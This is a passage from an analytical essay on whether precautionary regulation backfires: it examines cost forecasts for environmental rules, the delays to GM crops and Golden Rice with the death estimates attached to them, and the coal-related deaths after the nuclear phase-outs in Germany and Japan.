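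These counts do not prove that regulators are biased. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, explains why with an example. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The best forecast is 100, which is right on average. But the ratio of forecast to outcome will be either 2 or 0.67, and the average of those is 1.33. Anyone who averages such ratios will conclude that forecasts are a third too high when they are not. Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. If most rules are cheap and a few are extremely expensive, a forecaster who is right on average will be too high most of the time.

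Simpson, an economist at the EPA, therefore used a different test. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted to the outcomes and forecasts should pass through zero and have a slope of 1. For 18 rules, the line passed close to zero and had a slope of 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, so the data were consistent with forecasts being right on average. The individual forecasts were still poor, with the ratio of forecast to outcome ranging from 0.2 to 11. The sample is small and unusual, since eight of the 18 comparisons came from the Dutch plan and only one concerned an EPA rule.

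Industry's forecasts have a worse record. In a 1997 study of 12 rules by Hart Hodges, summarised by Simpson, industry's cost estimate was always too high, and in 11 cases it was more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues point out that some of those later figures were also forecasts. Anderson and Sherwood avoided that problem in 2002 by comparing forecasts for American fuel rules with actual price rises. Industry had forecast increases between nearly two and six times as large as those that followed, and the EPA's forecasts were closer.

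*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. Only a few had enough data to estimate a rule's total cost, so the review does not show whether cost forecasts tend to be too high or too low. But for nearly 70 per cent of the rules, the way firms complied differed substantially from what the EPA had assumed.

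### Why forecasts run high

Forecasters usually estimate the cost of a rule from the methods they already know. Regulators have a legal reason to do this, since they may have to convince a court that companies can comply using existing technology. Companies then look for cheaper methods. When American officials proposed a limit on the fungicide hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. According to Harrington and colleagues, farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and destroyed three animals.

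Invention takes time, however, and opponents of a rule often gain time by delaying it. Harrington and colleagues point out that a rule might have cost nearly as much as industry predicted if the government had imposed it at once. A low eventual cost may therefore show that a long phase-in period was worthwhile, and it does not prove that the original warning was foolish.

Legislators and regulators also make concessions, as with REACH, and do not always update the cost estimate afterwards. A study of 12 American rules found that regulators had made cost-saving changes to every one before it became final. These changes often come in the last days before publication, so Harrington and colleagues think many are never included in the official forecast.

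Companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate what a rule will cost them, and regulators depend on them for data. Firms will also complain about an official estimate that is too low but have no reason to correct one that is too high. Yet Oosterhuis and colleagues found little evidence that companies knowingly gave false figures. Honest forecasts can still be several times too high, because firms tend to assume the worst when nobody knows how technology will develop, and because their figures for an early draft of a rule often stay in circulation after the draft has changed.

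Luck has also made some rules cheaper to follow. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates of the cost of removing a ton reached $1,500. By 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Cleaning equipment worked better than expected, but the government had also deregulated the railways, which helped power stations get low-sulphur coal.

### Rules that cost more than forecast

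Harrington and colleagues found two rules whose total cost had been underestimated, both small: a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a safety standard for the powered platforms that window cleaners use. A rule requiring a third brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast, but they left it out because it concerned road safety. Vehicle emission tests were a more serious failure, because repairs cost slightly more than the EPA had expected and reduced pollution far less. In the Netherlands, climate measures cost about a third more than planned, though the Dutch plan as a whole cost less.

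Cost forecasts sometimes leave out part of what a rule covers. When the EPA estimated the cost of some hazardous waste rules, it left out batteries and fluorescent lamps because it was unsure whether the rules applied to them. The rules did apply, and a later exemption for such waste saved an estimated $200 million.

The larger problem is that most forecasts and most later measurements count only what firms spend on compliance. They leave out products that companies never developed and factories that they never built. A rule that discourages many such projects can therefore still look cheap in every study described above. One way to look for these lost projects is to see where companies invest.

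### Whether polluting industries move abroad

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that dirty industries move to countries with lax rules. Ackerman reviewed the research and found little support for it. A 1995 survey of studies on trade and the location of factories had found effects that were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on the method. The dirtiest American industries did not move to Mexico before or after the two countries joined a free trade area in 1994. Those industries' share of manufacturing fell in the United States, but it fell faster in Mexico. Some Mexican steel, aluminium and cement plants were cleaner than American ones, probably because they were newer.

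This is probably because other costs matter more. Few American industries spent over 2 per cent of their revenue on environmental compliance, and pulp mills spent the most, at 7 per cent. When American employers explained large layoffs to the government, they attributed about 0.1 per cent of the lost jobs to environmental and safety rules.

Ackerman, who wrote the review to argue that regulation is cheap, also reports two studies with contrary findings. One found that middle-income countries tend to export more from dirty industries as they grow, while rich countries export more from clean ones. The other found that American imports grew faster in industries with high pollution-control costs. Both effects were modest. In 2008 the economists Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found clearer evidence that American net imports rose most in industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.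 These findings show that costs affect trade, but the effects fall far short of industries moving abroad en masse.

The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business abroad, as opponents of strict rules on GM crops had predicted. In 2010 the EU approved BASF's Amflora potato, which makes starch for industrial use, more than 13 years after the first application. In January 2012 BASF announced the move, from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers and planned to cut about 140 jobs in Europe.

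Regulation was not the only cause. BASF said that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology, and a company cannot sell seed to farmers whose customers reject the crop. The move was also small for a company with more than 110,000 employees, and BASF stayed in Germany. But the business that left did research in a new field, and studies of factories and trade are poor at detecting that kind of loss.

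The difference between GM crops and chemicals lies partly in what a company gains by moving. European rules and public opinion had closed most of the European market for GM seed, so it made sense to do the research near American farmers. REACH applies to imported chemicals as well as those made in Europe, so a manufacturer that moves to Texas and sells to Germany does not escape registration. One exception is that companies in Europe need authorisation to use certain hazardous substances in manufacturing, while companies elsewhere can use them without it and export the finished goods to Europe. The European Commission conceded in 2018 that this could be harming European firms. In a study for the Commission, two-thirds of the companies surveyed saw no effect of REACH on their international competitiveness, but those manufacturers and importers that did see an effect tended to find it harmful.

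### The plant closures of 2025 and 2026

The European chemical industry is now shrinking. Cefic (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025 companies announced they would close plants able to make 37 million tonnes of chemicals a year, about 9 per cent of European capacity, with the loss of 20,000 jobs. The capacity planned in new investments fell from 2.7 million tonnes in 2022 to 0.3 million in 2025. Marco Mensink, Cefic's director general, described the industry as "under severe stress and breaking".

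These figures come from Roland Berger's *European chemical closures and investments radar 2022-2025* (2025), which Cefic commissioned. It combines public announcements with a survey of companies. The closures are real, but Roland Berger's *Europe's chemical industry structural reset* (2026) attributes them to weak local demand, worldwide overcapacity and rising imports from China, and high energy costs, as well as increasingly complex regulation. Among regulations, it singles out the EU's charge on carbon emissions, which is a separate law from REACH.

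The timing also makes REACH an unlikely main cause. Companies had met the last registration deadline by 2018, and closures rose sixfold only after 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas. Plants are closing in Japan and South Korea too. Deloitte reports that announced closures worldwide nearly doubled in 2025. Half of them were steam crackers, large plants that turn oil and gas products into basic chemicals. The steam cracker closures were split about evenly between Europe and Asia-Pacific.

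In 2019, ChemSec cited the industry's high profits in 2017 as a sign that the predicted disaster had not happened, but admitted that REACH might have nothing to do with the profits. Similarly, REACH may not have caused the industry's current losses. It may have made some weak plants slightly weaker, but no study has yet separated its effect from that of expensive gas.

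## The claim that delaying GM crops costs lives and harvests

Studies of compliance costs leave out the benefits of products that people never received because of a rule. Supporters of GM crops think losing these benefits is the main harm of precaution. They predict that the crops bring large gains and that restrictions keep people from getting them. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because even if GM seed raises harvests wherever farmers plant it, a ban does little harm in a country where farmers would not have planted the seed or shoppers would have refused the crop.

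### What farmers gained

The most widely quoted figures come from Klümper and Qaim's *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), which combines 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, GM seed raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and cut pesticide use by 37 per cent. Pesticide use fell with Bt crops but not with herbicide-tolerant ones. Yields and profits rose more in developing countries than in rich ones.

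Many of these studies compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who had not. People who try new seed early often have bigger farms, more schooling or better irrigation, so some of the difference in results may come from these advantages rather than the seed. Researchers can adjust for these advantages only if they have recorded them.

A trial in Bangladesh avoided this problem. Ahmed and colleagues randomly chose which farmers would get help growing Bt eggplant, which resists a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. Noack and colleagues report that these farmers harvested about 50 per cent more and spent about 40 per cent less on pesticides than farmers growing ordinary eggplant in other villages. This is strong evidence for one crop in one country, but a trial of this size can't show what would happen to prices if every farmer switched.

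Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops added $384.9 billion to farm incomes over those years, or about $106 per hectare. Slightly more than half of the gain went to developing countries. About a third came from lower costs, which helps explain why farmers buy GM seed even where it does not raise their yields. Brookes, who works for a British consultancy, builds such totals largely from farm studies, so they share those studies' weaknesses.

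### The comparison between North America and Europe

In an October 2016 article, the *New York Times* reporter Danny Hakim compared crop yields in the United States and Canada with those in western Europe, where farmers grow hardly any GM crops. He found no clear North American advantage, and also argued that GM crops had not reduced pesticide use as promised.

*Fact-Checking The New York Times on Genetically Modified Crop Yields*, published by the American think tank ITIF, reprints a letter of protest that seven scientists and commentators sent the newspaper. They called the premise false because plant scientists had designed GM crops to limit losses to insects and weeds, not to raise yields. This reply is weak, since a field that loses less to insects yields more, and the letter cites the 22 per cent gain in yields. (ITIF's introduction gives the gain as 37 per cent, apparently confusing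 it with the fall in pesticide use.) The letter's better point was that Hakim had compared total pesticide use in the United States with the total in France, a much smaller country, instead of comparing use per hectare.

Critics' most important objection was that Hakim had left out the developing world, where 17 million of the 18 million farmers growing GM crops lived. Hakim seems to have been roughly right about the countries in the comparison, and the National Academies' committee also found no clear sign of GM crops in American national yield trends. But American and European farmers already controlled pests fairly well before 1996, so GM seed could add little to their yields, and one would expect larger gains elsewhere.

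### What bans have cost

Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, studied whole countries instead of farms. They used a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons in turn. Suppose maize yields rise by 30 per cent in a country after it approves GM maize. Good weather or cheap fertiliser may explain part of the rise, so they subtract the change in yields of crops that have no GM version, such as wheat. If wheat yields rose by 10 per cent, maize gained 20 percentage points on wheat. But ordinary breeding may have improved maize faster than wheat everywhere, so they also subtract maize's gain on wheat in countries without GM maize. If that gain was 5 points, the estimated effect of approval is 15 points.

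They applied this method to 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. Before countries approved GM versions of a crop, their yields of that crop had followed the same trend as elsewhere, which suggests that those yields were not already rising faster. Ten years after approval, farmers were planting GM seed on about 80 per cent of the land under those crops, and average yields were about 40 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been.

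Yield gains vary widely around that average. In a country with the income and climate of the United States, only cotton yields rose. In a country like India, where pests thrive in the warm climate and many farmers cannot afford to control them, Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM maize would raise national maize yields by 64 per cent.

GM crops produced an estimated $39 billion in gains worldwide in 2019. Without bans on cultivation, the gains would have been an estimated $69 billion higher, so the world got only about a third of the possible benefit. Without GM crops, farmers would have needed another 48 million hectares, an area about the size of Spain, to produce the same harvest. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most from bans relative to its economy, because it is poor and warm and grows a lot of maize and cotton.

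Unlike the $39 billion, which is an estimate of something that happened, the $69 billion is a forecast for countries that had no GM harvest to measure. Few countries have approved GM crops, so Hansen and Wingender had to assume that climate and income affect all four crops in the same way. They also assumed that farmers in the remaining countries would adopt the seed about as readily as farmers elsewhere had, but good seed may not reach remote villages even after a government lifts a ban.

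Even the measured yield effect may be too high, according to Noack and colleagues. When GM crops increase the world harvest, prices fall, by 10 to 20 per cent in one study they cite. Farmers in countries without GM seed then earn less from the crop and may spend less on fertiliser, so their yields grow more slowly. This widens the gap with countries that grow GM crops, and the triple-difference method counts that widening as a gain from GM seed.

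A model that includes price changes gives a much smaller effect on consumption. In preliminary results from *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (2025), Barbosa, Han and colleagues find that GM crops increase world consumption of farm products by only 0.28 per cent, or 0.59 per cent in low-income countries. Potential maize yields rise by about 40 per cent in the model, but maize production rises by only 1.2 per cent because farmers move land to other uses. They have not yet modelled existing bans, and they leave out animal feed, which takes much of the world's maize and soybeans. They think their figures greatly understate the benefits, because the model covers only traits already on sale.

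### Whether restrictions are the cause

Romania provides unusually direct evidence that a rule can deprive farmers of a crop they want. Its farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1999 and by 2006 were planting them on about 80 per cent of their soybean land. They had to stop when the country joined the European Union in 2007.

European policy has also affected farmers elsewhere. Hansen and Wingender report that Mexico permitted GM soybeans in 2012 and then withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing exports to Europe. Many African governments ban GM crops partly for similar reasons.

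The expense of approval keeps other crops from reaching farmers at all. Noack and colleagues cite an estimate that getting one new GM trait through regulation costs its developer over $40 million, which most public institutes and small firms cannot afford. This favours the big seed companies, which many opponents of GM crops dislike. Laboratories have developed crops that resist fungi or tolerate drought, but governments have approved few of them.

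Besides the law, GM crops face consumers' distrust, which ending a ban does not remove. That distrust has discouraged companies from selling GM wheat and rice, and it contributed to BASF's decision to move its plant research to America.

### Golden Rice and the year 2002

The best-known claim that delay has led to deaths is about Golden Rice, a GM rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in its grains. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year and leaves many more vulnerable to infection. Scientists produced the first Golden Rice in 1999 and intended to give it to poor farmers.

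Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to early death or disability because Golden Rice was delayed for a decade. Earlier research estimated that India lost about 2.3 million life-years to vitamin A deficiency annually. On pessimistic assumptions, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these each year, or 2.04 million over ten years. The 1.4 million figure is lower because it is discounted, which gives less weight to later years.

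The two economists also estimated how much the Indian government must have feared the rice in order to keep waiting. In their model, waiting makes sense only if the feared cost is at least

G = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

Here N is the net benefit of the rice, $2.76 billion if a healthy life-year is worth $500, and the discount rate μ is just under 3 per cent. They set h at 0.1, meaning the government expects to learn after about ten years whether its fears are justified, and q at 0.5, an even chance that the fears are unjustified. The result is $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over the decade. They call this the economic power of the opposition, but they inferred it from the government's inaction without measuring anything opponents did. If there was no finished rice to approve, that alone would explain the inaction.

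Both results therefore depend on the assumption that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone disputed this in 2015. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had taken the date from the expectations of experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers, and that regulation had caused the delay. Regulators approve a single "event", meaning one insertion of the new genes at one place in the plant's DNA. Breeders then have to cross that plant into local varieties over several generations. Wesseler and Zilberman argued that without such rules, breeders could have worked on many events and varieties at once.

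Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* quotes Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover as calling the 2002 date "silly". They pointed out that as late as 2017 the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), which was developing the crop, said it still had to breed Golden Rice into varieties suitable for Asia and show that it improved people's vitamin A levels in ordinary conditions.

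Stone and Glover have the better case on the date. The first version of Golden Rice contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A child eating 100 grams of it a day would have got about a tenth of the recommended vitamin A, even with no losses in storage or cooking. The version that developers later submitted for approval was not published until 2005. The breeders' hopes for 2002 were a forecast, and developers' forecasts can be as unreliable as industry's pessimistic ones about rules. Regulation probably slowed the breeding, but nobody has worked out by how many years.

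The total depends heavily on the start date. The table multiplies 204,000 life-years by the number of years from the date the rice is ready to the start of 2012, without discounting.

| Rice ready at the start of | Years of delay by 2012 | Healthy life-years lost in India |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 | 2.04 million |
| 2007 | 5 | 1.02 million |
| 2010 | 2 | 0.41 million |
| 2012 or later | 0 | 0 |

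Even these figures are too high, because they count the full yearly benefit from the first harvest, and farmers usually take years to adopt a new variety.

### Approval and a court order in the Philippines

Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had cleared Golden Rice by 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. Farmers there harvested almost 70 tons in 2022, enough for at most about 600 people for a year.

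On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and Bt eggplant in a case brought by the farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace Southeast Asia. According to Bautista, in *CA stops GMO production*, the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. This reasoning comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

The country's science academy objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays its overdue innovations", according to NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists academicians and top scientists signed the national academy* (2024). In August 2024 the court dropped part of its order because that part would have affected developers of other GM products who had not been given a hearing, according to the Inquirer. It kept the ban on the two crops. PhilRice, the government institute responsible for Golden Rice, appealed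 to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

The ruling did not stop all GM rice. In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved the planting of a different variety, enriched with iron and zinc, as ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports. MASIPAG called for its immediate suspension. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes a MASIPAG officer's warning that seeds owned by corporations would replace traditional ones. PhilRice and IRRI, which developed this rice, are not companies. MASIPAG also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which is largely true but does not rule out that more nutritious rice would help.

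The restriction in the Philippines clearly withheld Golden Rice and the eggplant, since regulators had approved both and farmers had started to grow the rice. The evidence of harm is stronger for the eggplant, because the Bangladeshi trial measured what farmers gain from growing it. Nobody has run a comparable trial of whether Golden Rice improves the health of people who grow and eat it at home.

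It is also unclear how many poor children would have eaten the rice. Stone and Glover surveyed and interviewed more than 115 rice farmers in the Philippines and concluded that most commercial growers would not plant it without some incentive. Many families with deficient children have no rice land. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports that, in a later survey of 333 Filipino adults, people were more willing to eat Golden Rice if they had reliable information and expected to find it in shops. The Philippines had also halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that severe deficiency persists in South Asia and Africa despite such programmes, which is why they studied India.

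### An estimate of child deaths

The largest recent estimate, Olvera's *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026), attributes about 106,000 child deaths (range 71,000 to 141,000) in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024 to the campaign against Golden Rice. Olvera calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate and publishes the program behind it, so anyone can change the assumptions.

For each country and year, the program starts with the number of deaths among children under five and estimates the share due to vitamin A deficiency. It excludes children whom vitamin supplements already protect. It then multiplies the remaining deaths by the share of people eating Golden Rice and by a measure of how much the rice would help. In India, the rice would give a young child about 19 per cent of the recommended vitamin A. Olvera assumes farmers adopt the rice gradually, which is more realistic than assuming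 the same benefit every year from the start.

The published range reflects only one uncertainty, which is how far vitamin A reduces child deaths. Pooled trials of supplements suggest a reduction of 12 to 24 per cent, although the largest trial, carried out in India, found almost none. Other assumptions matter at least as much:

- Olvera has the rice reaching Indian farmers in 2009. If it reached them in 2014 instead, the program would give about 27,000 deaths in India, not 79,000.
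- The program assumes that 65 per cent of the beta-carotene survives three to six months of storage. The study it cites found only about 13 per cent left after ten weeks. With that figure, the total for all eleven countries falls to about 40,000.
- In the program, about 40 per cent of Indian children are deficient in 2017. A national survey from 2016 to 2018, which used newer methods, found under 18 per cent. The lower rate would halve the estimate for that year.

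Each of these corrections reduces the total, and combining them would reduce it much further. Other corrections might raise it, since breeders could have produced rice that had more beta-carotene or lost it more slowly in storage. The dashboard's estimate of 210,000 to 425,000 blinded children is harder to defend. It is based on the assumption that deficiency blinds two to four times as many children as it kills. But the program's estimate for India alone in 2010 is roughly 280,000 deaths from deficiency, and at that ratio the number of children blinded there would exceed the usual estimate for the whole world.

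Olvera's figures also count every year without Golden Rice as a result of the campaign. The clearest cases of official delay are the Philippines and Bangladesh. Developers applied for approval in both countries in 2017, and regulators in Bangladesh have still not decided. The two countries account for about 5,000 of the 106,000 deaths, and about 2,100 of those fall before 2017. About three-quarters of the total comes from India. Wesseler and Zilberman blame domestic opposition for the lack of progress there, which is plausible, but India has never had a Golden Rice variety ready to plant. Delay has probably led to some children's deaths, but the evidence does not support a figure as high as 100,000.

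### Europe's rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fall under the EU's law on GM organisms. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules if their changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding, though companies must label the seed. Plants with more complex changes stay under the existing law.

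The exemption excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide. These two traits account for nearly all the gains that Hansen and Wingender measured, so the reform does little to recover the harvests they estimate Europe has forgone. It also would not cover Golden Rice, which carries genes from maize and a bacterium. It may help with traits such as drought tolerance and disease resistance, where the cost of approval has been a large obstacle. The Philippines also assesses gene-edited plants separately, and had approved five such crops by late 2025 while the ban on Golden Rice continued.

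## The claim that less nuclear power means more deaths from coal

For much of the past 50 years, countries that did without nuclear power often burned coal for electricity instead. Opponents of restrictions on reactors therefore argued that precaution would itself kill people. Petr Beckmann, an electrical engineer at the University of Colorado, made this case in his book *The health hazards of NOT going nuclear* (1976). He thought no large source of energy could be safe, but argued that nuclear power was far safer than the alternatives and that coal killed people steadily, without accidents that would make the news.

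In a preface dated autumn 1979, Beckmann estimated that a coal plant with the output of the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island, 843 megawatts, would cause about 62 deaths a year. He applied the same rate to the undamaged reactor next to it, which was idle. That reactor stayed shut until October 1985. At Beckmann's rate, coal would have killed about 400 people by then if it had replaced all of the reactor's electricity.

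A plant of that size running 70 per cent of the time produces about 5.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, so Beckmann was assuming about 12 deaths per TWh. Later researchers have mostly used higher figures.

### Lives saved by the reactors that countries built

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. It took death rates from an earlier European study, which counted deaths from accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. Those rates were about 28.7 deaths per TWh for coal, 2.8 for natural gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. For coal in China, the paper used 77 deaths per TWh.

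They then had to decide what would have replaced each reactor. If a reactor produced more than 65 per cent of its maximum output over time, they assumed that coal would have replaced it, and otherwise gas. This gave about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas worldwide. Outside China, the number of deaths prevented by each TWh of nuclear power was therefore about

0.95 × 28.7 + 0.05 × 2.8 − 0.07 ≈ 27

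The result depends heavily on the assumed share of coal. With half coal and half gas, the same method would give about 1.1 million deaths prevented, and with gas alone about 190,000. The rule for choosing the fuel is also arbitrary, because how steadily a reactor runs is weak evidence of what a country would have burned without it. France and Japan got much of their electricity from oil before they built most of their reactors, but the calculation leaves out oil. The death rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction, from 7 to 114 deaths per TWh. Beckmann's figure of 12 is towards the lower end of that range.

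Uncertainty about nuclear accidents matters much less. Kharecha and Hansen's method gives 4,900 deaths from nuclear power, which they think is too high. Replacing that figure with 9,000, the highest of the UN agencies' forecasts of eventual deaths from Chernobyl, would barely change the total, and nuclear power would still be far safer than gas.

A newer dispute concerns reactors that have had no accident. Researchers at Harvard reported in December 2025 that cancer was more common among people living closer to nuclear plants in Massachusetts, and in 2026 they reported a similar pattern in cancer deaths nationwide. Tilson and Stein criticise the design of both studies in *Two New Papers Are Wrong About Cancer Risk from Nuclear Plants*. Distance from a plant is a poor substitute for a measured radiation dose, so these results are not yet a good reason to revise the comparison with coal.

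Kharecha and Hansen compared the actual number of reactors with none. Their comparison supports Beckmann's view that nuclear power is much safer than coal, but it does not show how many people died because of precaution. Estimating that number requires cases in which a government restricted nuclear power and someone measured what followed.

### Germany after 2011

In early 2011, Germany's 17 reactors produced roughly a quarter of its electricity. Within days of the Fukushima accident, the government took the older ones offline, and eight never reopened. It closed the rest in stages.

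German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled. This does not prove that coal didn't replace nuclear power, because the right comparison is with how much coal Germany would have burned if the reactors had kept running, which nobody could observe directly.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the effect of the phase-out with a machine learning program. They trained the program on data from 2010 to 2019 on electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the power lines to predict each power plant's hourly output. They then used it to predict output with and without the closures, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains the method. They found that coal plants and net imports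 of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

The published paper puts the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. News reports, such as World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, often cite the paper as estimating 1,100 deaths a year. That figure comes from a 2020 draft, which put the total cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range, so its death count may be too high as well.

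The eight reactors that closed first could have produced about 59 TWh a year if they ran 80 per cent of the time. As a rough check, Kharecha and Hansen's death rate implies about 1,700 deaths a year if coal had replaced all of that output. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 deaths in total. All these figures work out to far more than one death a week.

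The phase-out also removed the risk of an accident at the closed reactors. Germany had closed 11 by the end of 2019. Using the figures from Wheatley and colleagues of $100 billion per core melt and one melt in 3,000 reactor-years, those closures would save about $370 million a year. If a melt cost $500 billion, they would save about $1.8 billion a year, still less than the low end of the range for the phase-out's cost. These estimates leave out savings on nuclear waste, which would have to be very large to reverse the result.

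Stirling's argument that holding back nuclear power helps renewable energy may apply to Germany, where the two policies were politically linked. But a wind farm that replaces a closed reactor cannot also replace a coal plant. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power, even after they allowed for faster investment in renewables.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima accident, and most stayed shut for years. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied how this affected household heating. Power companies imported more coal, oil and gas, which cost more than running the reactors, and the government let them raise household electricity prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region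 but by only 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had never used nuclear power.

These differences let Neidell and colleagues separate the effect of prices from other changes after the earthquake. Households used less electricity within a month or two of a price rise, especially in winter. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating. The researchers compared deaths in months with similar temperatures but different electricity prices, and found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population, and over 4,500 in the whole country.

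These people died from cold, so the study does not test Beckmann's claim about coal. It fits another of his arguments, that plentiful energy keeps people healthy. Deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuels would be additional. The national figure assumes that people in small towns responded as people in large cities did. Part of the price rise came from expensive oil on the world market. The government could have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating for old and poor people while the reactors were closed.

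Neidell and colleagues compare their figure of 4,500 deaths from the shutdown with a forecast of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation, a ratio of about 35 to 1. They present the result as a warning about precaution and titled the 2019 draft *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. But the forecast of 130 leaves out the more than 2,300 deaths that Fukushima Prefecture attributes to displacement. With those included, the shutdown killed about twice as many people as the accident. Closing reactors briefly to inspect them was sensible after a tsunami had overwhelmed one plant's defences, but the evidence counts against keeping nearly all of them closed for years.

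### Reactors that nobody built

The largest estimates concern plants that were never built. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares how fast the number of operating reactors grew in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl, and finds that growth fell sharply in democracies. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that the world has 389 fewer plants as a result. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements to estimate how much each plant reduces air pollution, and concluded that the slowdown had led to the loss of 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States. They say the worldwide figure "should not be interpreted literally".

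Makarin and colleagues' estimate of 318 million years of life is probably much too high. Divided among 389 plants, it comes to over 800,000 years per plant. At Kharecha and Hansen's rate for coal, a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time would prevent about 200 deaths a year. If each death shortens a life by ten years, the reactor would save about 76,000 years of life over the whole period from 1986 to 2024, less than a tenth of the estimate per plant. Some plants have more than one reactor, but that explains only part of the gap.

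The timing is also wrong for the United States. Makarin and colleagues counted reactors when they began operating, often a decade or more after a company had ordered them. American companies placed their last order of the period in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl. The number of working reactors would have stopped growing around 1990 even without the accident.

Other parts of the paper are more convincing. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to election campaigns, and members of Congress voted against nuclear power more often when they had received more of this money. British members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against nuclear power, but did not speak more about health or clean air. Some of the opposition to reactors therefore probably came from competitors. Democracies that built few new reactors also kept their old ones running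 for longer, and older reactors have more incidents, a trade-off between risks that opponents of new plants seldom mentioned.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated what would have happened if reactors had kept getting cheaper and companies had kept building them faster, as they did until about 1970. In the most optimistic scenario, nuclear power would have prevented 9.5 million more deaths by 2015 than it did. Lang assumed 60 deaths per TWh of coal, which is about twice the European rate but reasonable for a world in which China burns much of the coal.

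The weaker assumption is that the early trends would have lasted. If they had, an American reactor would have cost about $350 per kilowatt of capacity by 2015, but the real cost was around $4,000. The early prices may also have been below the cost of building reactors, because in the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a group of them at fixed prices and lost money.

### Why American companies stopped ordering reactors

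American electricity companies began to abandon nuclear projects well before Three Mile Island. By the end of September 1974, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. More postponements and cancellations followed in 1975. The American Physical Society notes that companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

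The main reason was that companies no longer needed so much new capacity. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the collapse in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report. Electricity demand had grown by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, a rate that doubles it in ten years, and most companies assumed this growth would continue when they planned new plants. From 1973 to 1982, after oil prices had jumped, demand grew by only 2.6 per cent a year, which doubles it in 27 years. Companies were also short of money, because inflation and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for plants that would earn nothing for a decade.

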